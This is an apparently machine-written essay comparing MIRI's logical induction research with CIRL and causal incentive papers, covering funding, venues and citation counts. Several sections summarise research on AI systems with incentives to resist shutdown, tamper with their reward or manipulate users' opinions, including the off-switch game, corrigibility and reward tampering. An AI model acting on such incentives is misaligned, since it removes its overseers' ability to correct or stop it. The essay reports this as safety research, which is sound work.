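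On balance, however, its advisers' opinions and arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of the research. Another reason for the larger grant was that Open Philanthropy had by then funded several other AI safety groups, so it worried less that a large grant would look like a special endorsement of MIRI. It aimed to provide about half of MIRI's budget. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the increase depended on MIRI raising the other half elsewhere.

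The positive review is the strongest expert endorsement of logical induction on record, but only a one-sentence summary of its praise is public. Open Philanthropy didn't publish the review, and told someone who asked that it didn't have permission to share the reviewer's name or reasoning. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the reviewer checked the long proofs, admired the basic idea, or expected it to help with machine learning. The 2016 reviews are public and contain detailed criticism, but they are about logical induction's weaker precursors.

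Lewis's lost bet has the same limitation as evidence. It shows that the funder's opinion improved, largely because of one reader.

### Dewey's assessment

Earlier in 2017, Dewey had published his own view of what MIRI called "highly reliable agent design", its attempt to describe reasoning and decision-making completely and from first principles. The work covered logical uncertainty and the problem of agents that reason about one another. Dewey agreed with MIRI that AIXI and similar theories were unsatisfying, and that people should be very worried about an advanced AI if they couldn't describe what it was doing in a way that gave them confidence in it.

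He still thought this research, once mature, had only about a 10 percent chance of significantly helping people build safe AI. He doubted that the first advanced systems would resemble MIRI's theories closely enough for the theories to apply. He knew of no complete theory of this kind that had helped anyone fix or design a real AI system, although two accomplished researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work. He also thought that training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of was more promising and, if it worked, would leave little for MIRI's theories to add.

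Dewey counted the shortage of enthusiastic AI researchers as evidence against the agenda. He considered whether MIRI's unusual style and position outside academia might explain the shortage, but noted that the 2016 reviewers had generally described the papers accurately and praised the HOL paper. He acknowledged a counterexample in MIRI's work on decision theory, which few professional philosophers had taken up even though he was fairly sure it was a significant advance in philosophy.

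Soares replied that basic theory often helps indirectly. For example, engineers can use probability theory to understand what a good learning method should achieve, even when they can't follow the theory exactly. He hoped that a theory of logical uncertainty would be useful in the same way. Dewey still wanted MIRI to continue at about its existing size, because few other funders would support such work and a 10 percent chance that it would be very helpful was worth pursuing.

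His doubts apply to reflective oracles as well as logical induction, since both describe ideal reasoners far removed from working systems. The doubts concern usefulness, and he didn't claim to have found a fault in the mathematics of either.

### Later grants

In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $2.65 million over two years, and in 2020 it gave $7.7 million. A committee's combined judgments determined the size of the 2019 grant, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019), which describes the pros and cons much as before and reports no new technical review. None of the experts in the commissioned reviews assessed Cartesian frames, which first appeared in October 2020, four years after those reviews.

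## How does the record compare with assistance games and causal incentive papers?

Assistance games and causal incentive analysis are mathematical theories of idealized agents. Researchers developed them, like the MIRI work, to make advanced AI safer. The main difference in their record is that large AI conferences have published papers on both theories.

### Paperclips and staples

An assistance game has two players, a human and a robot, who receive the same reward. The reward depends on what the human wants, which only the human knows at the start. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), usually shortened to CIRL, introduced the first version. All four authors were at the University of California, Berkeley.

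Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers people's goals from their behavior. A robot that watches people in the morning can learn that they want coffee, but it should then bring them coffee rather than want coffee itself. The method also assumes that people act as efficiently as they would alone. Someone who quickly makes a cup while the robot watches teaches it less than someone who shows it where the spare coffee is and what to do if the pot stays on the heat too long.

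Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the cooperative version with office supplies. The human's preference between paperclips and staples is a number θ between 0 and 1, and p paperclips and q staples together are worth

θp + (1 − θ)q.

The human moves first and makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. At the start it considers every value of θ equally likely, and its only evidence is what the human made. If the average of the values it still considers possible is above 5/9, its best choice is to make 90 paperclips. If the average is below 4/9, it should make 90 staples, and in between it should make 50 of each.

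Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. Working alone, the human would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But a robot that expects this behavior would learn from the two staples only that θ is below 0.5. It would estimate θ at 0.25 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, giving up 0.02, the robot concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

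By the same arithmetic, the human should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. Sharing a reward leads the human to teach and the robot to learn, without either being told to.

The paper also tests this idea in a simulated navigation task. The human first steers the robot around a grid where some areas are worth more than others. The robot then starts from a random place and has to navigate on its own. An efficient demonstration goes straight to the best area and stays there, but the robot learns little about the rest of the grid, so an instructive demonstration visits other good areas too.

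Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot did better on every measure after instructive demonstrations. But a program played the human, so the experiment shows how people ought to teach such a robot, not how they do. The robot learned best when it expected the human to be fairly efficient but not perfect. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, and one that expects perfection can't distinguish between the many goals with the same best route.

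### One planner instead of two

Finding the best strategies for two cooperating players who see different things is extremely hard in general. Each player has to allow for everything the other might have seen, and general methods take doubly exponential time. CIRL is easier because the human's only private information is θ, which the human learns at the start.

The proof uses a hypothetical coordinator who sees everything except θ. On each turn, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule that assigns an action to every possible θ. In the office example, the rule might be to make two staples if θ is below 0.45, two paperclips if it is above 0.55, and otherwise one of each. The coordinator then learns something about θ from what the human makes.

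The coordinator faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of one agent planning with incomplete information. The POMDP's number of hidden states is the number of world states multiplied by the number of possible values of θ, so it doesn't grow with the length of the game. The robot can also play optimally by tracking only the current state and its beliefs about θ.

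The reduction let researchers apply existing planning algorithms to CIRL, but the problem was still difficult. If the human has three possible actions and θ has ten possible values, the coordinator must choose among 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules on every turn, each assigning an action to every value of θ. Malik, Palaniappan and Fisac worked with several of the original authors to remove this exponential growth in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2018. Because the human knows everything relevant and can work out the best action for the actual θ, the coordinator doesn't have to search through these rules.

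Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the coordinator is unrealistic because nobody can program a human to follow an agreed strategy. They leave for future work the question of how a human and a robot would come to respond well to each other if they chose their strategies separately.

### From an off switch to Minecraft

NeurIPS published CIRL, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in 2016. The paper is nine pages long in the proceedings and its proofs are in supplementary material, much as the proofs for the TARK paper on logical induction are in the preprint. The conference's page for CIRL lists preference learning, active learning and game theory as keywords, all familiar subjects to the NeurIPS audience.

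The same four researchers wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, published in 2017 at IJCAI, a large general AI conference. In an interview with AXRP (2021), Dylan Hadfield-Menell discussed it alongside CIRL as work on assistance games. In the game, a robot can take an action, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −8 to the human. Taking it is worth 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, the human will allow the action when it is worth 10 and stop it otherwise, so waiting is worth 5 on average. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the off switch alone. That reason disappears if the robot is certain what the human wants, and it weakens if the human often makes mistakes.

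*Inverse Reward Design*, published at NeurIPS in 2017, applies similar reasoning to the goals engineers write down. It treats a written reward function as evidence of what its designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. If a robot trained on grass and dirt encounters lava for the first time, it shouldn't treat lava as harmless just because the reward function doesn't include it.

MIRI's researchers criticized assistance games in the same mathematical terms. Ryan Carey, then at MIRI, showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that an error in the robot's list of possible human goals can remove its reason to obey a shutdown command. If the true goal isn't on the list, the robot may become confident in a wrong one and have no reason to obey. The paper appeared in 2018 at a conference on AI ethics run by AAAI and the Association for Computing Machinery.

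For years, most solvable assistance games were small. AssistanceZero, which appeared at ICML in 2025, trains an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft, where the human could have more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. It adapts AlphaZero, which learned to play chess and Go by planning with a neural network, and adds predictions of the human's actions and goals. In a study with real players, the assistant reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a building. Nobody has reported a comparable working system based on the logical induction algorithm, which was published in the same year as CIRL.

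### What a causal influence diagram shows

Causal incentive analysis is a way to work out what an AI system has a reason to learn or control. Its main tool is the causal influence diagram, a causal graph with extra nodes for decisions and utilities. An arrow from a variable into a decision means the agent knows that variable's value when it decides. Every other arrow means that one variable affects another.

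One of the examples that Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use is a system that chooses which posts to show people online. The main chain of arrows in a simple diagram of this system is

original opinions → opinion data → posts shown → later opinions → clicks.

"Posts shown" is the decision and "clicks" is the utility. Another arrow runs from original opinions to later opinions, because people don't change completely, and one runs from posts shown to clicks, because people can only click on what they see.

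A system can have an incentive to control a variable only if a path of arrows leads from its decision, through that variable, to its utility. Users' later opinions lie on such a path, so the system may have a reason to change what its users think. Their original opinions don't, because no path leads from the posts to them.

This test is defined by what would happen if the decision no longer affected the variable. Suppose that angry posts make users more extreme, and that extreme users click six times a day while moderate users click four times. If the system showed angry posts but users kept the opinions they would have had after seeing calm ones, clicks would fall from six to four. The system therefore benefits from changing opinions, so it has an "instrumental control incentive".

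If extreme and moderate users clicked equally often, the diagram would look the same but there would be no incentive, so a path shows only that an incentive is possible. Everitt and colleagues prove that the test is sound and complete, meaning that some choice of numbers creates the incentive if and only if there is a path.

The test also suggests rewarding the system for the clicks it would be expected to get if users kept their original opinions, calculated from the opinion data. Later opinions would then have no arrow to the utility, so changing them would not increase the system's reward. The posts might still change people's opinions as a side effect, since this redesign removes only the incentive to change them.

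*Agent Incentives* gives similar tests for three other concepts. A variable has value of information if the agent could do better by knowing it before deciding, and value of control if the agent could do better by setting it directly. A response incentive exists if the best decision depends on the variable. In the example, the system would do better if it could set its users' original opinions, and its best choice of posts depends on them, but it can't change them. A response incentive can also be a sign of unfairness, for example if the best prediction of a student's grade changes with the student's race.

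These results apply to diagrams with one decision. In a later paper, Chris van Merwijk, Carey and Tom Everitt extended the test for value of information to many diagrams with several decisions. The research group's website, Causal Incentives, lists that paper under AAAI 2022.

### The umbrella example in both theories

*Agent Incentives* and *Cartesian Frames* are the closest match in this comparison. Both came out in 2021 and propose an abstract way to describe agents, and neither depends on training an AI system. Garrabrant's umbrella example shows how much they differ.

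In a causal influence diagram, whether to take an umbrella is the decision, and the agent's comfort is the utility. Arrows run from the umbrella and the weather to whether the agent gets wet, and from getting wet to comfort. The agent can therefore have an incentive to control whether it gets wet, but not to control the weather. If it looks outside first, the diagram gains an arrow from the weather to the decision, whereas the Cartesian frame gains two new options.

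The theories also differ on what counts as control. In the Cartesian frame, the agent doesn't control whether it gets wet, because it can prevent this but can't ensure it. The possibility of a meteor strike removes all control in the frame, but it makes little difference in the diagram if the strike is unlikely, because the umbrella still affects how comfortable the agent will be on average.

A causal influence diagram includes a goal, which makes it more useful than a Cartesian frame for predicting what an agent will try to do. However, the modeller decides at the start which nodes in the diagram are the agent's decisions. Cartesian frames are more useful for asking what the agent is, since the same worlds can have many different frames.

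*Discovering Agents*, published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023, addresses this gap. Everitt and his co-authors define an agent roughly as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. For example, if someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, an ordinary thermostat would keep switching it on in the cold, whereas a person would stop. The paper uses this definition to develop a procedure for finding agents in experimental data. Garrabrant had wanted to describe agents without fixing their boundaries beforehand, so the two theories share part of their subject, though they use different mathematics.

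### Where the causal papers appeared

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford reported that Carey and Everitt founded the causal incentives working group in late 2020. Carey had moved to FHI from MIRI, and Everitt worked at DeepMind. The group soon had four papers in what FHI called major AI conferences and journals. The AAAI conference published *Agent Incentives* in May 2021, in its track on the philosophy and ethics of AI. The same conference accepted the group's paper on how learning systems respond when people override their actions.

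The research is slightly older than the group. In a LessWrong post summarizing their progress, Everitt, Carey and colleagues date their first papers on incentives and causal influence diagrams to about two years earlier. They also discussed technical details in the comments, including a weaker condition on what players must remember in diagrams with several agents. Garrabrant used the same forum, but their post summarized papers that were also available in conference proceedings.

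Some of the group's later theorems are about idealized agents in general. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, by Jonathan Richens and Everitt, appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2024 and received an honourable mention in the conference's paper awards. Richens and Everitt prove that an agent that keeps making nearly optimal decisions after many different changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. They do this by showing how to reconstruct the model from the decisions the agent would make in each case.

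A follow-up with two more authors appeared at ICML in 2025. It proves that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals over many steps must contain a model that predicts its environment. The proof recovers the model by offering the agent pairs of goals. In a simplified version, the agent must commit to a door opening either at most r times in a hundred tries or more than r times. The value of r at which the agent switches reveals its estimate of how often the door opens. Everitt (2025) explained that reaching a wide range of goals requires less causal knowledge than coping with changes to the environment.

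The conferences that accepted these papers mostly publish research on trained systems, but the papers' main results are theorems that don't depend on any particular system. None of the three MIRI ideas has appeared at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR or AAAI. The closest is the grain of truth paper, which appeared at UAI. Garrabrant did publish at SODA, a leading algorithms conference. dblp, a database of computer science publications, lists a 2016 paper there by Garrabrant and Igor Pak on the difficulty of counting certain permutations.

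### Citation counts

Two websites that compile citation data listed about 724 citations for CIRL and about 39 for logical induction in 2026. These counts are secondhand, and searches in December 2026 found no matching pages on Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar or OpenAlex. The searches also found no counts for four of the other works in the table.

| Work | Where it appeared | Citations | Where and when read |
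|---|---|---|---|
| CIRL | NeurIPS 2016 | About 724 | Aggregator, 2026 |
| Logical induction | Preprint, 2016 | About 39 | Aggregator, 2026 |
| *Agent Incentives* | AAAI 2021 | No figure found | – |
| *Cartesian Frames* | Preprint, 2021 | No figure found | – |
| *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning* | *Synthese*, 2021 | 50 | Scopus, December 2026 |
| *Reflective Oracles* | LORI 2015 | No figure found | – |
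| *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* | UAI 2016 | No figure found | – |

On these figures, CIRL has almost 19 times as many citations as logical induction. The comparison is reasonable in some respects, since both papers date from 2016, came from Berkeley and had long-term AI safety as a motive. But CIRL is about robots that learn from people, which was already a busy research area, while logical induction is about beliefs in mathematics.

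The figure for logical induction is probably too low, since it may leave out citations of the TARK version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. That version has five authors, but its arXiv page credits Garrabrant "and 14 other authors", apparently because software read the authors' affiliations as more names. An error like this can make it harder for a database to match a reference to the right paper.

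Correcting for such problems would shrink CIRL's lead but not erase it, so the lead itself is much more certain than its size. If the TARK version had another 39 citations, all from different papers, CIRL would still have about nine times as many. If the aggregator had missed three quarters of the citations to logical induction and none of those to CIRL, CIRL would still have between four and five times as many.

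Over ten years, CIRL averaged about 72 citations a year and logical induction about four. The searches found no yearly figures for either paper, so it isn't clear whether the gap opened immediately or grew over time. Machine learning grew so much in those years that CIRL's citations could have risen every year even if its share of researchers' attention had fallen. The NeurIPS conference, for example, accepted fewer than 600 papers in 2016 and more than 5,000 in 2025.

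*Agent Incentives* and *Cartesian Frames*, both from 2021, can't be compared by citations because there is no count for either. The nearest substitute is another paper on causal influence diagrams, *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues. It studies when a learning system would interfere with the process that rewards it instead of doing the task, for example by altering the program that calculates the reward. The Australian National University's research portal lists 50 citations for it in Scopus, Elsevier's subscription database.

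Scopus mainly covers journals, books and conference proceedings, so its counts are usually lower than those of databases that search the web. A Scopus count of 50 suggests that this paper has been cited at least about as often as logical induction, despite coming out later. The figures come from different databases, so they don't give a precise ratio.

The paper appeared in *Synthese*, a philosophy journal, and Hutter co-wrote it, so he has contributed to both traditions. Its count of 50 is far closer to logical induction's 39 than to CIRL's 724, which suggests that some of CIRL's lead may be particular to CIRL.

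### Use and mention

A high citation count could consist mostly of passing mentions. The arXiv searches found eight papers that cite logical induction, and three of them made substantial use of the idea. No comparable sample is available for CIRL or *Agent Incentives*, so the share of citing papers that use either formalism is unknown.

If three eighths of logical induction's 39 citations came from papers that really used it, there would be about 15 such papers. CIRL would match that number if only 2 percent of its citing papers used its formalism. The three-eighths figure is unreliable because it comes from only eight papers, several of them from MIRI's own circle, but CIRL's share would have to be extremely low for it to lose its lead.

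Many of the clearest uses of CIRL also came from its inventors. The faster planning method, the off-switch game and AssistanceZero all share authors with the 2016 paper, so none would count as an outside citation. Carey's paper on shutdown commands came from a different group and used the formalism to find a weakness in it.

Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, none of whom wrote the CIRL paper, studied nearly the same problem in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (ICML 2022). Their agent must learn a shared reward by working with a partner who already knows it. For logical induction, fewer researchers outside the original group have worked on a similar problem.

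Causal influence diagrams also have users outside the group that promotes them. For example, Levine's survey for mathematicians includes an open problem about them.

### An assistance game needs a grain of truth

Both traditions bear on how the robot should interpret the human's actions when the human's best strategy depends on that interpretation, a question CIRL leaves open. In the office example, making one paperclip and one staple is a good way to teach only if the robot understands it as teaching. The robot's beliefs about the human must therefore include a strategy that accounts for the robot's own reasoning.

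A forum post, *attacking the grain of truth problem using bayes savage*, argues that nobody can prove reasonable guarantees for CIRL under nearly realistic assumptions without solving the grain of truth problem. The post calls the work of Leike and colleagues the most serious attempt so far. It also says their method has a drawback for this purpose, because players who explore by Thompson sampling lose a lot of reward before they learn to play well.

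The published work on assistance games mostly leaves out the case that reflective oracles were designed to handle, in which the human and the robot are each reasoning about the other. The 2016 paper assumes that both players can agree on their strategies in advance, and AssistanceZero plans against a fixed model of how people build. These assumptions let researchers find solutions and test them.

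## What explains the difference in citations?

CIRL may have far more citations than logical induction for five reasons unrelated to the quality of the work: the size of the field, how familiar the formalism was, the venue, the authors' standing, and how hard they tried to publish. Critics of MIRI offer a sixth, that its results are less useful or less impressive. The two papers differ in all of these ways, so comparing them can't show which reasons explain the gap. Comparing logical induction with other MIRI papers is more helpful, because they come from the same institution but differ in subject or venue.

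### The size of the field

Far more people write about machines that learn from humans than about probabilities for mathematical sentences. But a larger field doesn't automatically give its papers more citations, because it also has more papers to cite. Suppose every paper cites 30 others in its own field. If the field publishes the same number of papers every year, its average paper eventually collects 30 citations, whether that number is 30 or 5,000.

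Growth makes a difference, though, because machine learning expanded so quickly after 2016 that a paper like CIRL had few competing papers of its own age and a rapidly growing number of later authors who might cite it. The best-known papers in a large field can also collect many more citations than those in a small one. TARK accepted 33 papers in 2025. If it had accepted that many at each of its four meetings from 2019 to 2025, and every paper had cited logical induction, that would have added only 132 citations.

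Field size could therefore explain much of the gap, but only if people in the field notice the work. Economics is a large field, but that hasn't visibly increased citations of the work on reflective oracles.

### A familiar formalism

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that CIRL reduces to a kind of planning problem that AI researchers already knew how to approach. Causal influence diagrams add two kinds of node to Pearl's causal graphs. On a smaller scale, reflective oracles also connected with existing research, since most of the people who took them up already worked on AIXI.

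Cartesian frames fit this explanation less well. They are Chu spaces, which category theorists have known about for decades, yet category theorists have ignored Cartesian frames. A theorem by Andrew Critch is a better test, because it came from MIRI, used a well-known formalism and appeared in a respected journal.

The theorem is about programs that play the prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's source code. Game theorists had studied this since the 1980s. Their standard solution was a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so it defects against a program that does the same thing but is written differently. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, a 2014 workshop paper by LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, proposed FairBot, the proof-seeking program in Levine's survey. FairBot cooperates with another FairBot even if their code is different.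 It also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although it would score higher by defecting. A second program, PrudentBot, avoids this by also requiring a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

These programs can search for proofs of any length. *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb’s Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (Critch, 2019) extends the result to programs that must stop searching at a certain proof length. The logician Pavel Pudlák had already studied proofs of limited length. Critch explained in a blog post, *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, that Pudlák's results would have given a fairly quick proof, except that these programs often refer to the lengths of the proofs written about them.

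Critch's paper used a well-established branch of logic, addressed a puzzle game theorists recognized, and passed review at *The Journal of Symbolic Logic*. Five years later, in April 2024, the publisher's page showed three citations. This is probably an undercount, because publishers' pages tend to miss citations from preprints and Critch had posted an earlier version in 2016 under a different title. Even so, a familiar formalism and a good journal don't seem to have been enough to attract many citations. Few people work on the lengths of proofs, so the low count fits the explanation based on field size.

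### The venue

MIRI's *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) is nearly the reverse case. It defines a corrigible AI system as one that cooperates when its creators try to correct it. By default, a rational agent has a reason to resist being shut down or given new goals, because either would usually interfere with its current goals.

The paper is about finding a utility function that would make an agent shut down when someone presses a button. The agent must have no incentive to prevent or cause the press, and any systems it builds must also shut down when the button is pressed. None of the proposals met every requirement, and MIRI called the problem "wide-open" in its October 2014 announcement.

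Three of the four authors worked at MIRI, and the fourth, Stuart Armstrong, was at FHI in Oxford. The paper appeared in January 2015 at a workshop on AI and ethics, held alongside the main AAAI conference. The December 2026 searches found no citation count for it, so it can't be ranked against the others on this evidence, but it is possible to see who took up the idea.

Stuart Russell, a co-author of CIRL, was the principal investigator on MIRI's *Corrigibility in AI systems*, a research proposal that adopts the 2015 definition of corrigibility. Causal incentives researchers also took up the idea. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023), published at UAI, defines a variant called shutdown instructability and shows that a system with this property shuts down appropriately, preserves people's autonomy and avoids harming its user. Carey had once worked at MIRI, so this interest wasn't entirely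 independent, but the idea had reached both of the research traditions that did well at the large conferences.

Appearing at a workshop therefore did not stop "Corrigibility" from attracting citations. It may have attracted them partly because it posed a problem that most AI researchers could understand in a minute and left it unsolved, whereas "Logical Induction" presented a finished solution in more than 120 pages.

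Garrabrant also co-wrote a preprint that attracted outside interest. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) classifies the ways a measure stops being reliable once people try to maximize it. An economics database lists a 2019 paper by Oliver Braganza on the choice of sample sizes among the papers that cite it. One such citation is slight evidence, but it shows that a MIRI preprint could reach an economics audience on a subject economists already discussed.

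The venue is also partly a result of the subject. MIRI's list of publications includes a theoretical paper from NeurIPS 2018, *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, by Armstrong and Sören Mindermann. It shows that people's behaviour doesn't reveal what they want unless one makes assumptions about how they fall short of being rational. This is a problem for inverse reinforcement learning, a subject NeurIPS reviewers knew well. If a familiar subject helps a paper get into NeurIPS, and being published there brings it readers, then treating subject and venue as separate advantages counts the same effect twice.

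### The authors' standing

CIRL's four authors were all at a leading university, and one of them, Russell, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Nobody at MIRI had a comparable reputation among AI researchers. "Logical Induction" has five authors, and SciSpace, a site that compiles citation data, gives undated totals of 291 citations for Critch, 212 for Soares, 194 for Garrabrant, 135 for Taylor and 21 for Benson-Tilsen. Their combined total of 853 is not much more than CIRL has by itself, even though it counts their joint papers several times.

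These totals can't show that low standing caused the low count, because they include the citations that need explaining. A fair test would use the authors' reputations before 2016.

There is some evidence against this explanation. Russell's work on corrigibility shows that an eminent researcher was willing to use an idea from MIRI. SciSpace lists 759 citations for only eight papers by Yudkowsky, so working at MIRI didn't prevent him from being widely cited. But his publications include chapters for general readers on AI risk and ethics, one written with the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and such chapters have a much wider audience than a proof.

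### How hard did MIRI try to publish?

MIRI was ambivalent about academic publication from early on. In October 2016, a staff member answering questions about MIRI's fundraiser said that it definitely planned to publish more in venues like UAI, which had accepted two papers by its researchers and associates that year. But the same person argued that a nonprofit's advantage was its freedom from the academic pressure to publish, so recreating that pressure would be a mistake. Technical writing was also one of MIRI's main bottlenecks, according to another comment.

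MIRI tried to find an academic audience for logical induction. Critch presented it at the University of Pennsylvania's Logic and Computation Seminar in November 2016 (Critch 2016). In *Selected papers*, an online list that also includes work from 2017, Critch described it as "under review". It never appeared in a journal, and the public record doesn't show whether referees rejected it or its authors stopped trying to publish it.

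Other MIRI papers did reach journals, but slowly. According to MIRI's record of revisions, Soares and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein presented *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper on decision theory, at a workshop in March 2017 and revised it for *The Journal of Philosophy* in November 2019. Critch's theorem appeared in a journal three years after the preprint.

In early 2018, Dunja, a philosopher of science, criticized this record in the Effective Altruism Forum post *How effective and efficient is the funding policy of Open Philanthropy*. Dunja objected to Open Philanthropy's $3.75 million grant to MIRI, which followed one anonymous expert's praise of logical induction. Dunja pointed out that the grant was more than twice a typical starting grant from the European Research Council, that MIRI had published no journal article since 2015, and that logical induction was still not in a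 journal. Dunja recommended that funders use a panel of experts and consider each applicant's publications.

Dunja had missed the TARK paper, and computer scientists often value conference proceedings at least as much as journals. But Dunja's point about journals was correct at the time. MIRI lists twelve works for 2016. UAI published two, an AAAI workshop accepted three, and two more were on their way to journals by 2020. The other five are preprints and technical reports. MIRI had seven research staff and a budget of about $1.75 million in 2016.

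The blog Slate Star Codex defended MIRI against similar complaints by pointing to its publications, conference talks and research workshops. Participants at one workshop had proposed a way around a classic theorem about truth in formal logic, and Baez had praised the proposal as potentially interesting.

MIRI then moved further from academic norms. Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, announced that November that most new results would stay inside MIRI unless it decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety. The policy had several motives:

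- Researchers could make faster progress if they didn't have to explain half-formed ideas to outsiders.
- They had found that they thought more freely in closed meetings.
- A better theory of reasoning might help people build more powerful AI as well as safer AI.

Soares illustrated the last worry with two mathematical examples. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with an upper and a lower limit, so rounding errors can't go unnoticed. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and publishing something like it would be harmless. Probability theory, however, helped researchers invent the neural networks that now recognize images. He thought it was very hard to tell in advance which of the two a new idea would resemble.

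He expected the policy to make it harder to recruit researchers, get feedback and attract donors. The following May, MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) described the policy as covering MIRI's research overall.

The secrecy policy can't explain why few people cited the original papers on reflective oracles and logical induction, which were already public when MIRI announced the policy. MIRI also released Cartesian frames openly two years later. But secrecy may have reduced the number of follow-up papers, which would have cited the originals and shown outsiders how to use them.

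Soares's remarks about writing are more relevant to the earlier papers. He called the aim of MIRI's research "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. He complained that AI had no venue for papers whose main achievement was making their authors less confused. He also apologized that his own academic papers did a bad job of explaining what had confused him in the first place. By 2018, MIRI was encouraging its researchers to treat explanation as a secondary priority, which is bound to mean fewer readers for a theory.

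### After the policy

The last agent foundations papers on MIRI's list are Garrabrant's two from 2021, on Cartesian frames and factored sets, and the list has nothing for 2022 or 2023. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI said it had turned to policy partly because of growing hope for international agreements to halt frontier AI development. When the agent foundations team left that June, MIRI said the team's members would continue as independent researchers.

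That August, Demski (2024) wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. Demski had been out of work for over a month, had not yet found funding, and had spent much of the first half of the year taking part in the decision instead of doing research. The split surprised a reader of MIRI's newsletter, because MIRI wanted to pause AI development and the reader thought a pause was meant to gain time for research like this.

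MIRI, which introduced all three ideas, no longer appears to be developing them, though former members have continued on their own. In December 2024, a member of its communications team told the forum user Roko that MIRI still did some alignment research, "though much less than before". In June 2026, its list had seven works dated 2024 or 2025, all on AI governance or testing AI systems. This change can't explain the gap in citations, which had years to build up before 2024, but it will probably make the gap harder to close.

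### Are the results less useful or less impressive?

MIRI's critics have a simpler explanation, and Soares accepted part of it in 2018, when he wrote that machine learning researchers weren't using logical induction and were "not supposed to". He thought it was valuable because it made it possible to write down a theory that gave sensible probabilities to mathematical statements, which nobody could do a few years earlier. He also quoted Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, who said that without the concept of deconfusion, MIRI's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane".

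Lack of practical use can't be the whole explanation, because assistance games also had little practical use for most of their first decade. But they gave other researchers problems to work on, such as speeding up the planning method or changing what the robot knows about the human. Citations mostly measure how useful a result is to people who write papers, and it can be useful to them long before anyone can build something with it. Logical induction offered fewer obvious next steps to researchers who didn't already share MIRI's interests.

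A weaker explanation is that the work was unimpressive. Other researchers took up the corrigibility paper even though it didn't solve the problem it posed. Logical induction impressed at least one outstanding researcher, the anonymous reviewer of 2017, but has few citations. Technical achievement therefore seems to be a poor guide to which of MIRI's ideas spread.

Some of Open Philanthropy's reviewers made a related criticism that is harder to dismiss. They doubted that MIRI's definitions captured the problems it wanted to solve. Researchers who agreed would have had good reason not to build on the work, and they would rarely have published a paper explaining why. A lack of citations therefore doesn't show whether researchers had rejected the work or never heard of it.

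### What so few papers can't separate

| Work | Where it appeared | Subject | Evidence of uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares and colleagues | AAAI workshop, 2015 | Shutting down AI systems | No count found; UAI published a paper on a variant in 2023 |
| Critch | *The Journal of Symbolic Logic*, 2019 | Proofs of limited length | 3 citations (publisher's page, April 2024) |
| Manheim and Garrabrant | Preprint, 2018 | Measures that fail as targets | Cited in economics; no total found |
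| Garrabrant and colleagues | Preprint, 2016, and TARK, 2017 | Beliefs about mathematics | About 39 citations (aggregator, 2026) |

These cases favour explanations based on the audience. The ideas that spread addressed problems many people already had, and a better venue didn't bring wide attention to a paper on a narrow subject. But only two of the four cases have a citation total, and those totals come from sources that count differently. The cases also can't separate the size of a field from the usefulness of a result, since a result that more people can use has a larger field almost by definition. They don't show how much the authors' standing mattered either, because no eminent AI researcher has written a comparable paper on logical uncertainty.

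The two MIRI papers in UAI's 2016 proceedings allow a cleaner comparison. One presented the solution to the grain of truth problem. The other, *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Armstrong, was about learning systems that people can stop without teaching them to avoid being stopped. Since both appeared at the same conference in the same year, the venue could not explain a large difference between their citation counts in a single database, but the subject or DeepMind's name could.
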